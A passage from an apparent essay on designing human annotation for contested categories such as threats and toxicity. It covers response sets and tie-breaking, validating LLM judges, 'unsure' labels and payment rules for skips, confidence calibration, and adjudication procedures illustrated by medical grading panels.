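| Share answering "yes" if ties mostly go to "no" | 100% | 0% | 10% | 40 + 0 + 4 = 44% "yes" |
| Share answering "yes" if ties mostly go to "yes" | 100% | 0% | 90% | 40 + 0 + 36 = 76% "yes" |

The majority label changes from "no" to "yes", although nobody has changed their mind about which answers are reasonable. Something as small as a sentence in the guidelines about when to be cautious could cause this shift. If people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could hurt someone, as Balagopalan and colleagues suggested, ties in a task about rule violations will lean towards "no violation".

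Forced answers alone can't reveal how many annotators found both answers reasonable. A result of 44% "yes" could also come from a group in which 44% find only "yes" reasonable, 56% find only "no" reasonable, and nobody finds both reasonable. That group is deeply split, whereas a group in which some people find both answers reasonable might settle its differences with a clearer guideline. Hiring more annotators would measure the 44% more precisely without showing which kind of group produced it. A soft label of 44% threat and 56% not has the same limitation.

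Guerdan and colleagues proved this in general. Even if annotators make no errors, their response sets can be recovered from single answers only when the schema has an option for every response set they might hold. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" label is enough if the instructions tell annotators to choose it when, and only when, they find both answers reasonable. If some annotators use "maybe" only for posts with missing context, the label no longer matches the response set. Longer lists of labels need checkboxes, because even three labels allow seven response sets.

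The full model also allows for mistakes. It adds a second table, E, for the chance that an annotator overlooks a reasonable answer or accepts an unreasonable one:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* describes the response sets that annotators would give if they read carefully. Suppose a quarter of the people who would accept both answers read hastily and see only the case for "yes". Then 50% accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. If nine in ten of those who accept both still choose "no", the forced result is 53% "yes" instead of 44%, and the majority has flipped again, this time because of carelessness.

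The model assumes that all annotators break ties the same way on a given case, which is doubtful for moral and legal categories. Someone who has received threats may lean towards "threat", while a free-speech lawyer may lean the other way. Two teams could then agree on which answers are reasonable and still produce opposite majorities, which would make forced answers even less trustworthy than the model implies.

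Response sets let whoever is responsible for the decision choose how to resolve the tie. In the example, 80% of annotators consider "yes" reasonable and 60% consider "no" reasonable, so some consider both reasonable. A platform might send a post to a moderator if at least half of annotators find "threat" reasonable, in which case it would send this one. A school might call the police only if hardly anyone finds "not a threat" reasonable, so it wouldn't call about this post, given the 60% figure. With forced answers, both would have to rely on a figure of 44% or 76% that partly reflects the annotators' habits.

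### The toxicity experiment

Tie-breaking also complicates comparisons between a model's answers and people's, because models have tie-breaking tendencies too. Two raters can agree about which answers are reasonable and still give very different answers when forced to choose one. A model can also score well because it breaks ties the way the annotators do, even if its judgments of which answers are reasonable differ from theirs.

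Guerdan and colleagues tested this on toxic language, using Civil Comments, a public set of online comments rated by people. They measured how often a judge model and the human raters would make the same decision to allow or suppress a comment. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Mistral Small did best on this measure but ranked only seventh on agreement with forced answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on agreement with forced answers, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers eleven rating tasks and nine commercial models. Across those tasks, judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The models are now old, so the size of the gap matters more than the rankings.

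The toxicity result depends on an assumption about the human raters, who gave only forced answers. The comments were categorized as "very toxic", "toxic", or a combination of "not toxic" and "hard to say". The raters could express doubt, but the combined category makes it impossible to tell which comments they doubted and which they considered not toxic. The doubtful comments were therefore grouped with the negatives, whereas CLAUDETTE's uncertain cases were grouped with the positives.

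To deal with this, the researchers varied β, the chance that a rater who chose the combined category would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. An earlier version of the experiment, with five models, shows how much the results depend on β.

| Assumed β | Claude Sonnet 3.5: same decision as humans | Mistral Small: same decision as humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
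| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Sonnet is the better judge if β is 0.2 or less, and Mistral Small is better from 0.3 upwards. Agreement with forced answers favoured Sonnet throughout, because those answers don't change when β does. To check whether 0.3 was plausible, Guerdan and colleagues looked at the values of β implied by the models' own ratings. The two models closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44, but the other three ranged from 0.04 to 0.11. These values are weak evidence about people. The perfect score at 0.4 is also odd, and may mean that almost every comment fell on the same side of the cut-off. The experiment shows convincingly that the choice of judge can depend on how people break ties, but it is much weaker evidence that Mistral Small was the better judge of toxicity.

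The same unknown affects counts. If a comment is classed as toxic when at least half of raters would accept that label, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubles the estimated share of toxic comments. A regulator comparing two platforms' figures for abusive posts would therefore want to know what each platform told its annotators to do when they were unsure.

A project can measure how its raters break ties. According to Guerdan's notes to the published code, about a hundred paired ratings, each with a forced answer and a response set, are enough to reconstruct the response sets for a larger dataset reasonably well. A team labelling threats could collect that many in a small pilot.

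Simulations by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the extra option can also save money. When the schema had a label for every response set, one rating per item was as good for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without such a label. In the simulations, human error usually affected the choice of judge less than tie-breaking did, even with an error rate of 30%. Errors in the human ratings put every judge at a similar disadvantage, so the ranking changes little. The errors still matter to a project that needs the right label for each message, and Guerdan and colleagues found that they could considerably distort estimates of how common toxicity is.

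### Defaults when nobody lists the options

Annotators also fall back on familiar answers when they have to think of the options themselves. Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, studied this with pairs of sentences that have no linking word between them. For example, "therefore" could link "John missed the bus" and "He was late to work". The word an annotator chooses shows how they think the sentences are related, and many pairs allow more than one reading.

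In an earlier project, online workers typed any linking word they liked for about 6,500 pairs, then picked a more precise word if their first one was ambiguous. Yung and Demberg had workers label the same pairs again by choosing from a list of 28 words. They call the second method "forced choice", but both methods asked each worker for a single answer, and they differed in whether workers could see the alternatives.

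| | Workers type a word | Workers choose from 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of different labels per pair | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Average share of workers giving the most common label | 51% | 40% |

Workers who typed their own words chose two common relations, "result" and "conjunction" (roughly "therefore" and "and"), twice as often as those who chose from a list. In one example, a speaker says that some members of the European Parliament had a misplaced concern about interfering in a country's internal affairs, then adds that Parliament has never been slow to comment on such matters. The combined label was "conjunction" when workers typed freely and "reason" when they chose from a list. Workers who labelled German, French and Czech versions from a list also gave "reason".

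Different recruits aren't the only cause of the difference, because all sixty workers who did enough of both tasks for a fair comparison used a wider range of labels with the list. Some of the extra variety could still be error, since the earlier project removed workers who performed poorly along the way, while the new one did no further screening once labelling began. Yung and Demberg acknowledge that real differences in interpretation are hard to separate from mistakes. But while the two methods' combined labels matched for only 43% of pairs, they matched for 71% when any label with more than a fifth of the votes could count as a match. Much of the apparent conflict was therefore over which of several acceptable readings ranked first.

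The effect may be smaller for legal annotators, who know their categories better than online workers know types of sentence relation. Even so, the study supports showing "both answers reasonable" as an option beside "threat" and "not", because an optional comment box relies on annotators to think of that answer unprompted. People also agreed more when they overlooked alternatives, which is another reason not to treat high agreement as a sign of good labels.

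### The case against an uncertain class

An uncertain class gives annotators an easy way to avoid work. A reviewer paid per document can finish a difficult batch quickly by marking most of it "unsure", and a moderator who fears blame for a bad decision has a similar motive to use the label. Survey researchers have the same problem with "don't know" answers. If annotators overuse the uncertain label, the project gets firm answers only for the easiest cases.

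An uncertain label also postpones a decision that somebody has to make. A platform must leave a post up or take it down, and a party to a lawsuit must hand over a document or withhold it. Courts must also decide eventually, and the law has rules for cases that nobody can settle. An annotator who has just read the whole thread may be better placed to decide than a supervisor who sees the post a week later.

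A middle label also creates a less obvious problem by replacing one boundary with two. Annotators who used to disagree about where "threat" ends can now disagree about where "unsure" begins and ends. Some of the barristers' disagreements involving "unsure" may have been real differences about the documents, but others may have come from different ideas of how much doubt the label required.

Guerdan's notes discuss a version of the first objection, that response sets will give engineers little information if annotators always tick several boxes. They argue that forcing a single answer only hides the uncertainty. This is a good reply when annotators are really unsure, but it doesn't address laziness. An annotator who ticks both boxes on every post gives no more information than one who guesses. The notes also suggest that response sets may take less effort than forced answers on simple questions,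 because annotators no longer have to break ties, and more effort on long lists. They call for more research on this.

Reason codes are a better defence against dumping. An annotator who chooses "unsure" must also select a reason, which determines who gets the case. "Not enough information" sends it to someone who can retrieve the rest of the conversation, "rule unclear" to whoever writes the guidelines, and "both answers reasonable" to an adjudicator. A supervisor can check a sample. If the full conversation was on the screen, "not enough information" was the wrong code, and an annotator who repeatedly makes that mistake needs training or a reprimand. Reason codes won't be perfectly reliable, since kinds of doubt overlap, as they did with the man on the roof. Having two annotators independently give reasons for the same fifty cases would show how reliable the codes are.

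It also helps to ask annotators who choose "unsure" which label they would give if they had to pick one. This removes most of the incentive to use "unsure" as a shortcut and provides a provisional label for cases that can't wait. The answers also show which labels annotators favor when they are unsure.

Postponing a decision is worthwhile only if someone with more authority, time or information will make it later. Hart's argument for taking responsibility supports sending an unclear rule to the person who can change it, but not adding it to a queue that nobody reads. A small project with no adjudicator may do better with a forced choice and an explicit instruction, such as "if both answers are reasonable, choose 'threat'".

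Such an instruction makes the forced answers much easier to interpret. If the annotators in the worked example follow it, 80% will answer "threat", which is the share who find that label reasonable. If the instruction favours "not" instead, 40% will answer "threat", which is the share who find no other label reasonable. A project with two comparable groups of annotators could give each group a different one of these instructions. The 40-point difference between their results would give the share of annotators who find both answers reasonable, without adding a third label.

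## Abstaining and stating confidence

An annotator abstains when she leaves a post unlabelled. She may do so for reasons unrelated to the post, such as knowing the writer or nearing the end of her shift. Abstaining makes no claim about the post, whereas labelling it "uncertain" does, so that label can be wrong like any other. A confidence rating is a claim about the annotator's own answer, and she can attach one to any label, including "uncertain".

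Suppose four annotators read the letter to the housing official ("People like you end up in the river") under guidelines that don't cover predictions of harm.

| Annotator | Label | Confidence in that label | What she thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | threat | 55% | It reads like a threat, but a colleague could easily talk her out of it |
| Beth | rule unclear | 95% | She knows every page of the guidelines, and nothing in them settles the letter |
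| Carla | none | none | It is obviously a threat, but the official is her cousin |
| Dina | rule unclear | 55% | She can't find a rule, but may have missed a paragraph |

Beth is confident that the case is indeterminate, and she is far more confident than Anna. Storing her answer as "50% threat" would lose this, because someone who was guessing would get the same entry. A plain "skip" button would mix her answer with Carla's, although Carla has no doubts.

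*Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) is about choosing which cases to send to annotators who are free to decline. In one version of its model, people decline more often when a case is harder to classify, so a refusal helps engineers locate the boundary between categories. How much it helps depends partly on r(1 − r), where r is the chance of getting an answer. This product is 0.25 when annotators answer half the time and about 0.05 when they answer 95% of the time. The model assumes that, among cases with the same measured features, declining is unrelated to the true label. That assumption would fail if annotators skipped the most frightening threats because they didn't want to read them.

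### What a skip should pay

Online labelling platforms usually pay people per completed task, so people answer questions they aren't sure about. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) looked for a payment rule that would make them skip those questions.

Suppose a right answer pays 1, a wrong answer pays 0 and a skip pays T, an amount between 0 and 1. An annotator whose confidence in her best answer is p can expect to earn

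p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

from answering. If she wants as much money as possible, she answers when p is above T and skips when it is below. With T at 0.75, she answers if she is 80% sure and skips if she is 60% sure. On a yes-or-no question T has to be above 0.5 to have any effect, since nobody is less than 50% sure of the answer she prefers.

Paying for correctness requires some questions with known answers. The project therefore mixes these gold-standard questions in with the rest, without telling annotators which ones they are, and bases payment on how annotators answer them.

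*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that paying for skips means the same budget buys fewer labels, so offering an unsure option saves money only under certain conditions. Simply adding up the payments also pays people well for doing no work. Someone who skips everything collects T times the maximum, and someone who tosses a coin for every yes-or-no question collects half the maximum on average.

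### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou multiply rewards instead of adding them. The reward starts small. Each right answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero, though the annotator still gets any minimum payment the project guarantees. With three gold questions, a T of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer.

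| Result on the three gold questions | Payment if the project adds | Payment if it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 67 cents | 40 cents |
| Two right, one wrong | 53 cents | 0 |
| Three skipped | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Coin tosses on three yes-or-no questions, on average | 40 cents | 10 cents |

The incentive to skip is the same under both rules. An annotator who has built up a reward of *m* keeps *m* if she skips and can expect *m* × p/T if she answers, so answering is better only when p is greater than T.

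Many payment rules have this property. Shah and Zhou added a condition called "no free lunch", which requires the minimum payment for anyone who answers all of their attempted gold questions wrong. They proved that only the multiplying rule satisfies this condition and still gives people the right incentive to skip, even though the condition sounds much milder than wiping out the reward after a single mistake.

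The proof starts from an annotator whose confidence is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so the payments have to satisfy

f(skip) = T × f(right) + (1 − T) × f(wrong)

Suppose she got one gold question wrong and skipped the rest. Under the no-free-lunch condition she earns the minimum, say zero. If she had instead answered one of the skipped questions, the formula requires her payments for a right and a wrong answer to average zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero. Repeating this step for the other skipped questions shows that a single wrong answer always reduces her payment to zero. So if none of her other answers is wrong, f(wrong) is zero and the formula gives f(right) = f(skip)/T, which is the multiplying rule.

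The condition can't be much stricter, because if skipping every question also paid the minimum, an annotator who was unsure about all of them could guess without risking any pay.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with nine tasks that ranged from labelling images to transcribing speech. Each task had three groups of 35 people. One group answered ordinary questions for a fixed payment per right answer, one could skip questions and was paid by the multiplying rule, and one chose among several confidence levels and was paid by an extended version of the rule. People who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. When Shah and Zhou took majority votes among three to eleven people on the five multiple-choice tasks, the skip option lowered the error rate in most comparisons,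 often by half or more.

These experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule, because the groups that got the new rule also got the skip option. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, and didn't expect people to master the rule in a few minutes for a few cents. *Millionaire* (2018), which promotes a rival method based on hints, reports a later test of the skip option on a speech task. Most people given the option skipped the difficult clips and answered several easy ones. They made very few errors, but a project most needs people for the difficult clips.

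Legal and moral categories cause a deeper problem, since the rule requires gold questions with exactly one correct answer. If a project used only clear threats and clear non-threats as gold, annotators would soon realise that finely balanced posts are never gold questions and could guess on them without risk. Using a senior lawyer's rulings on hard posts instead would reward annotators for predicting the lawyer, and one defensible disagreement would cost them the whole bonus. Senior lawyers also change their minds, as Grossman did about some of her TREC rulings, so an annotator could lose the bonus for an answer the lawyer later agrees with. The adding rule seems fairer for such work, despite what it pays to people who guess.

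Salaried lawyers face similar incentives because they can be blamed for mistakes. If a mistake hurts a reviewer three times as much as a correct label helps her, and skipping has no effect on her, she does best to skip whenever she is less than 75% sure. Forensic examiners also answer "inconclusive" more often when they know they are being tested.

### Do people skip to avoid thinking?

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Supporters expect it to keep people who have no opinion from inventing one. Critics expect some people who do have an opinion to choose it to avoid the effort of working that opinion out, a behavior they call satisficing.

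Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the two views of the "no opinion" option with nine experiments in three household surveys. The option appealed most to the respondents with the least education. According to Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, the interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone, and the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Many survey organisations followed the resulting advice to stop offering it.

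Elkjær and Wlezien tested the advice again online, with 4,810 Americans and eight political questions. All respondents could leave a question blank, but only half saw a "don't know" option.

| | No "don't know" option | "Don't know" option |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 19,240 | 19,240 |
| Questions without a substantive answer | 10 (0.05%) | 2,868 (15%) |

Letting people leave a question blank therefore had almost no effect. An annotation project that relies on blank answers to find doubtful cases may find none, even if its annotators are unsure about many.

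The results give some support to both sides. On the estate tax, 38.5% chose "don't know" when it was offered. Among the people who knew least about politics, about half favoured keeping the tax when the option wasn't offered, compared with 39% of those who gave an opinion when it was. This suggests that some people had been guessing. Those who gave an opinion when they could have chosen "don't know" were also surer of their answers, as one would expect if the least sure had dropped out. But across all eight questions the balance of opinion shifted by only about one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance. Many of those who chose "don't know" would apparently have split much like everyone else.

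Trained annotators differ from survey respondents in ways that weaken the objection. They have the document and the guidelines in front of them, so they don't have to recall a view about something they rarely consider. A supervisor can also check their work, which isn't possible with a respondent's opinion. But an annotator on her four-hundredth email may be more tempted to save effort than a respondent answering eight questions.

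There is little direct evidence on annotators. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 online recruits look at images of digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They cite earlier research to say that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage satisficing, but they didn't test this themselves. On average, 14% of annotators used "unsure" at least once for an ordinary handwritten digit, compared with 42% for an image that a computer had generated to be ambiguous. This difference is consistent with honest doubt, but also with laziness, because easy images take so little effort that annotators have no reason to avoid it by answering "unsure".

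A project can check whether an annotator is skipping cases she could label by returning some of them to her and requiring an answer. If she gets 95% of them right, she could have labelled them the first time. If she does no better than chance, she was right to skip them. The test works only for cases with an answer the project can check, so it can show whether she skips clear threats but not whether she avoids contested ones.

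### Words, percentages and calibration

An annotator who does answer can state her confidence in words, such as "fairly sure", or as a percentage. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided percentages because research in cognitive science has found that people are poorly calibrated when they estimate numbers. They cite evidence that people show little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they have to give numerical ranges. Shah and Zhou also prefer a few verbal levels, which they say people find more comfortable.

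Confidence stated in words is hard to compare, because "fairly sure" can mean 65% to one lawyer and 90% to another. A project can measure how often each annotator is right at each confidence level by giving her cases with known answers. Suppose an annotator who states percentages has the following record.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 2 points |
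| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points |

Her expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers at each level, is 8.5 percentage points. Her "90%" should count as about 75%. This estimate requires a reasonable number of answers, though, because even someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting three or more wrong out of ten.

An annotator can be well calibrated without being skilled. If half of all posts are threats, an annotator who answers "threat, 50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help distinguish threats from other posts. Projects can reward both calibration and skill with a proper scoring rule, which gives annotators the best expected score when they report exactly what they believe. One well-known rule penalises each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so an annotator who states a confidence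 of q loses (1 − q)² if she is right and q² if she is wrong.

Suppose an annotator is 70% sure that a post is a threat.

| Confidence she states | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Suppose an annotator is 70% sure of a label, and her penalty is the squared distance between her stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong). She minimises her expected penalty by stating 70%. If the penalty were the distance itself, she would do better to exaggerate, because she would expect to lose 0.42 by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%.

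### Weighting votes by confidence

A project can also use stated confidence to weight votes. The best weight for a vote with stated confidence p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)), provided that p is accurate, annotators make independent errors, and both labels are equally likely beforehand. A vote at 90% gets a weight of 2.20 and a vote at 60% gets 0.41, so one annotator who is 90% sure outvotes five who are 60% sure.

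If votes are weighted by the log-odds of stated confidence, an annotator who says she is 90% sure outweighs three colleagues who disagree with her at 60%. That is sensible if she is right 90% of the time. If she is right only 70% of the time, her weight should be 0.85, and the three colleagues should outvote her. Weighting by confidence therefore gives overconfident annotators too much influence over the result.

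Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, concluded from theory and simulations that asking workers for their confidence isn't worthwhile. Their simulated workers answered several yes-or-no questions, could skip any of them, and chose from a few confidence levels. The best weight for a worker didn't depend on the confidence levels. It was μ<sup>−n</sup>, where μ is the average accuracy of the answers people give and n is the number of questions that worker answered. If μ is 0.8, a worker who answers three questions gets a weight of 1.95, and one who answers a single question gets 1.25. In the simulations, votes weighted this way, with a skip option, were clearly more accurate than simple majority votes without one.

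The conclusion is broader than the result supports. The formula gives each worker a single weight for all her answers, so it can't account for her being sure of one and doubtful about another. It also relies on workers to skip the questions they are unsure of, and a careless worker who never skips would get the highest weight.

Findings about real people's confidence are mixed. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, reviews studies in which annotators' confidence ratings were usually reliable, but also reports that unskilled annotators tend to overrate themselves and very skilled ones to underrate themselves against their peers, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. By contrast, *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022) describes an experiment that contradicted a mathematical model of crowd workers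 based on the effect. In fact-checking, an exploratory study in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that more confident workers showed more bias in judging whether statements were true. It would be risky to assume either that confident annotators are right or that they are unskilled. It is safer to check how often each annotator has been right when she said she was 90% sure, and to use that figure in place of her 90%.

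Some projects weight votes by annotators' track records instead of asking how confident they are. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system in which annotators decide whether a shop product belongs in a price category. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1, which the system updates and can raise to 2. The system adds up the weights on each side and sends exact ties to a person. An abstention doesn't count as a vote and leaves the annotator's weight unchanged, since it neither agrees nor disagrees with the result. This works for groceries, but it could be unfair when annotators are labeling threats. An annotator who consistently and defensibly reads the rule more narrowly than her colleagues would keep disagreeing with the result and could lose influence.

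The most recent large comparison of confidence estimates based on annotators' votes is *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026). It treated the share of votes for a label as the probability that the label was correct, and compared this with the reference labels in 39 human-annotated datasets. Vote shares were underconfident, with an average gap of 12 percentage points. Dawid-Skene, a widely used statistical model that estimates each annotator's typical errors, was overconfident. Averaging the two and then rescaling the result on cases with known labels reduced the gap to 8.5 points.

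An example shows why vote shares are too low. Suppose eleven annotators are each right 70% of the time, independently, and they split seven to four for "threat". The vote share is 64%, but four votes on each side cancel out, leaving three for "threat", each with odds of 7 to 3. Multiplied together, these give odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. But if the annotators share a misreading of the guidelines, their errors aren't independent and 93% is too high. Such shared errors may be one reason models such as Dawid-Skene are overconfident.

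### Right about what?

All these calculations count how often an answer was right. For moral categories and many legal ones, the project has to decide what counts as right. An annotator who is "80% sure" that a post is a threat might mean that a court, the senior lawyer, most of her colleagues, or one colleague picked at random would agree. She might also mean that it really is a threat, whatever anyone else thinks.

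An annotator's measured accuracy and calibration can depend on whether her labels are scored against the majority or against a randomly picked colleague. Suppose 60% of competent annotators would label each of 100 posts "threat", and she labels them all "threat". She is right 100 times if the majority is the standard, but she can expect a randomly picked colleague to agree only about 60 times. If she stated 60% confidence on every post, she was badly underconfident by the majority standard but perfectly calibrated as a predictor of her colleague's label.

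The same thing happens with classifiers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that adjusting a classifier's confidence to fit majority labels leaves it systematically miscalibrated against the actual spread of annotators' judgements. Adjusting it to the full spread cut the error by 55 to 87% compared with a standard method. Using one label per case, from a randomly chosen annotator, came within 0.6 percentage points of the full-spread result. This works because, across many posts that 60% of annotators would call a threat, about 60% of the randomly chosen labels will be "threat".

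The finding that vote shares are underconfident also depends on whether each case has one true label. If it does, as Singer and colleagues assume, the seven-to-four split means the majority label is 93% likely to be correct. If the seven and the four hold different but defensible views, 64% is a reasonable estimate of the share of the wider pool of annotators who would choose that label, and raising it to 93% would hide the dispute.

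If Dworkin is right, some contested posts also have a correct label that no rational argument can force everyone to accept. An annotator may be well calibrated about those labels too, but nobody can check how often she is right. A project can at least avoid confusing this kind of confidence with the others by asking both how sure she is of her own label and what share of her colleagues would agree with it. A supporter of one of Gallie's bowling teams could answer "95%" to the first question and "30%" to the second without contradicting himself. Only the second answer can be scored against what colleagues say. Scoring the first answer that way would teach annotators to report the majority's view instead of their own.

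## Adjudication procedures

Suppose one annotator is 90% sure that the river letter is a threat, and another is 90% sure that it isn't. Their equal confidence gives no reason to prefer either label, so the case goes to adjudication. Projects differ in what triggers adjudication, what the adjudicator sees, whether she may answer "undecidable", and whether her ruling changes the guidelines.

### Five procedures

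The cheapest procedure sends a case to a third annotator of the same rank whenever the first two disagree. If the third annotator can't see the earlier labels, this is a majority vote in which the project pays for a third label only when it could change the result. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, pairs of ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina, and a third grader looked at every image on which a pair had disagreed about the presence of disease. The final grade was the median. If a pair answers "mild" and "severe", the third grader can't move the result outside that range. If a pair disagrees on a yes-or-no question, the third grader's answer becomes the result.

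A senior adjudicator has more authority. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph. Unless all three agreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided the grade. This takes more of the consultants' time than accepting two-to-one votes, but it lets them side with a lone dissenter who noticed something the other two missed. In a legal project, a senior adjudicator who also wrote the guidelines, as the senior lawyers at TREC did, can add a decision to them as a general rule.

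A project can instead ask the annotators to resolve disagreements themselves. They label every case alone, then meet to discuss the ones they disagree on until they reach a consensus. In the meeting, they hear each other's reasons and know who gave them.

In anonymous rounds of revision, participants share their reasons without their names. The practice comes from the Delphi method, a procedure for forecasting and policy questions. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Experts give estimates and reasons in a questionnaire, a facilitator summarises the answers and drops irrelevant comments, and the experts reconsider. This repeats until all the experts agree or for a fixed number of rounds.

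An appeal differs from the other four procedures because the person affected starts it. That person can also supply facts that no annotator had, such as the song quoted in the river letter.

The table gives the usual arrangements, which a project can change.

| Procedure | Trigger | What the adjudicator sees | Is "undecidable" allowed? | Does the ruling change the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
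| Third annotator | The first two disagree | The case, preferably without their labels | Rarely, since her job is to break the tie | Rarely |
| Senior adjudicator | Any disagreement, or an "unsure" label | The case, and often the earlier labels and reasons | If the project provides for it | Often, if she is in charge of them |
| Discussion to consensus | Any disagreement | Labels, reasons and who gave them | If the project provides for it | Yes, if the group writes down what it agreed |
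| Anonymous rounds | Any disagreement | Labels and reasons without names | Sometimes | Only if someone draws a rule from the comments |
| Appeal | A complaint | The case, the first decision and the complainant's account | Rarely, since the decision must stand or fall | Only if someone reports the ruling to whoever writes them |

An adjudicator who can't mark a case "undecidable" must pick a label, as the annotators had to. It would be better to let adjudicators return such cases with a reason code, though someone may still have to act on them under a default rule.

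Changing the guidelines can matter more than the ruling. In the procedure that *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes, people who disagree about a case discuss it and then together propose a guideline that would resolve similar disagreements. For the river letter, the guideline would be the missing sentence about predictions of harm, though someone would then have to relabel the earlier letters it covers. A record of the discussion is also useful. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) tested this with ten non-specialist eye-care professionals. Those who read the experts' discussions understood the reasons for a diagnosis better than those who learned only which of their own labels were wrong.

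### Retina specialists in a room

The best-known comparison of voting with discussion is *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a Google study of photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. This disease damages the retina and is graded on a five-point scale from none to proliferative. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs, then met face to face and discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

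The specialists' final answers put 210 photographs at moderate or worse. Individually, the three had identified between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote of their first grades would have identified 88% and missed 25, including 22 that would have been graded as free of disease. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, 97 of them to a more severe one.

These figures don't prove that discussion gives more accurate labels, because Krause and colleagues used the panel's final answers as the standard. Discussion therefore scores 100% by definition. The causes of disagreement are better evidence that discussion helps. Dust on a lens can look like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and a real bulge is easy to miss. A specialist who compared the panel's answers with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists attributed 69 of the 193 differences to missed bulges and 39 to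 disputes over whether a mark was a flaw in the image. People usually accept such corrections once a colleague points to the spot.

Other disagreements were about the grading rules. Some of the specialists had been counting fatty deposits as a sign of swelling if they lay within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, although the protocol's limit was one. The panel noticed this only during the discussions, and then reassessed every image it might have affected. The standard definitions also didn't settle some cases, such as an eye with so many haemorrhages that its grade might be moderate or severe. The specialists agreed on sharper definitions, which resolved many of the remaining disputes, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. A classifier that matches their labels may therefore disagree with doctors in an ordinary clinic, even if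 neither makes a mistake.

The panel's consensus labels also made improvements in the classifier easier to detect. When engineers gave it sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose by only about 0.01 measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus, where 1 is perfect. The engineers needed consensus labels for only 3,737 images to tune the classifier, which they trained on more than 1.6 million.

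### Would another panel agree?

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) used two panels in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, because a single panel can't show whether its consensus depends on its members. Three radiologists from one group and three from another read each of 1,100 chest X-rays. They looked for six findings, first alone and then in up to two rounds of anonymous written comments within their own panel. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. For two of the findings, radiologists could answer "hedge" instead of "present" or "absent".

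Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements within the panels. The table shows how closely the two panels' answers matched, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Finding | One radiologist from each panel | Majority votes | "Present" if any of the three said so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
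| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

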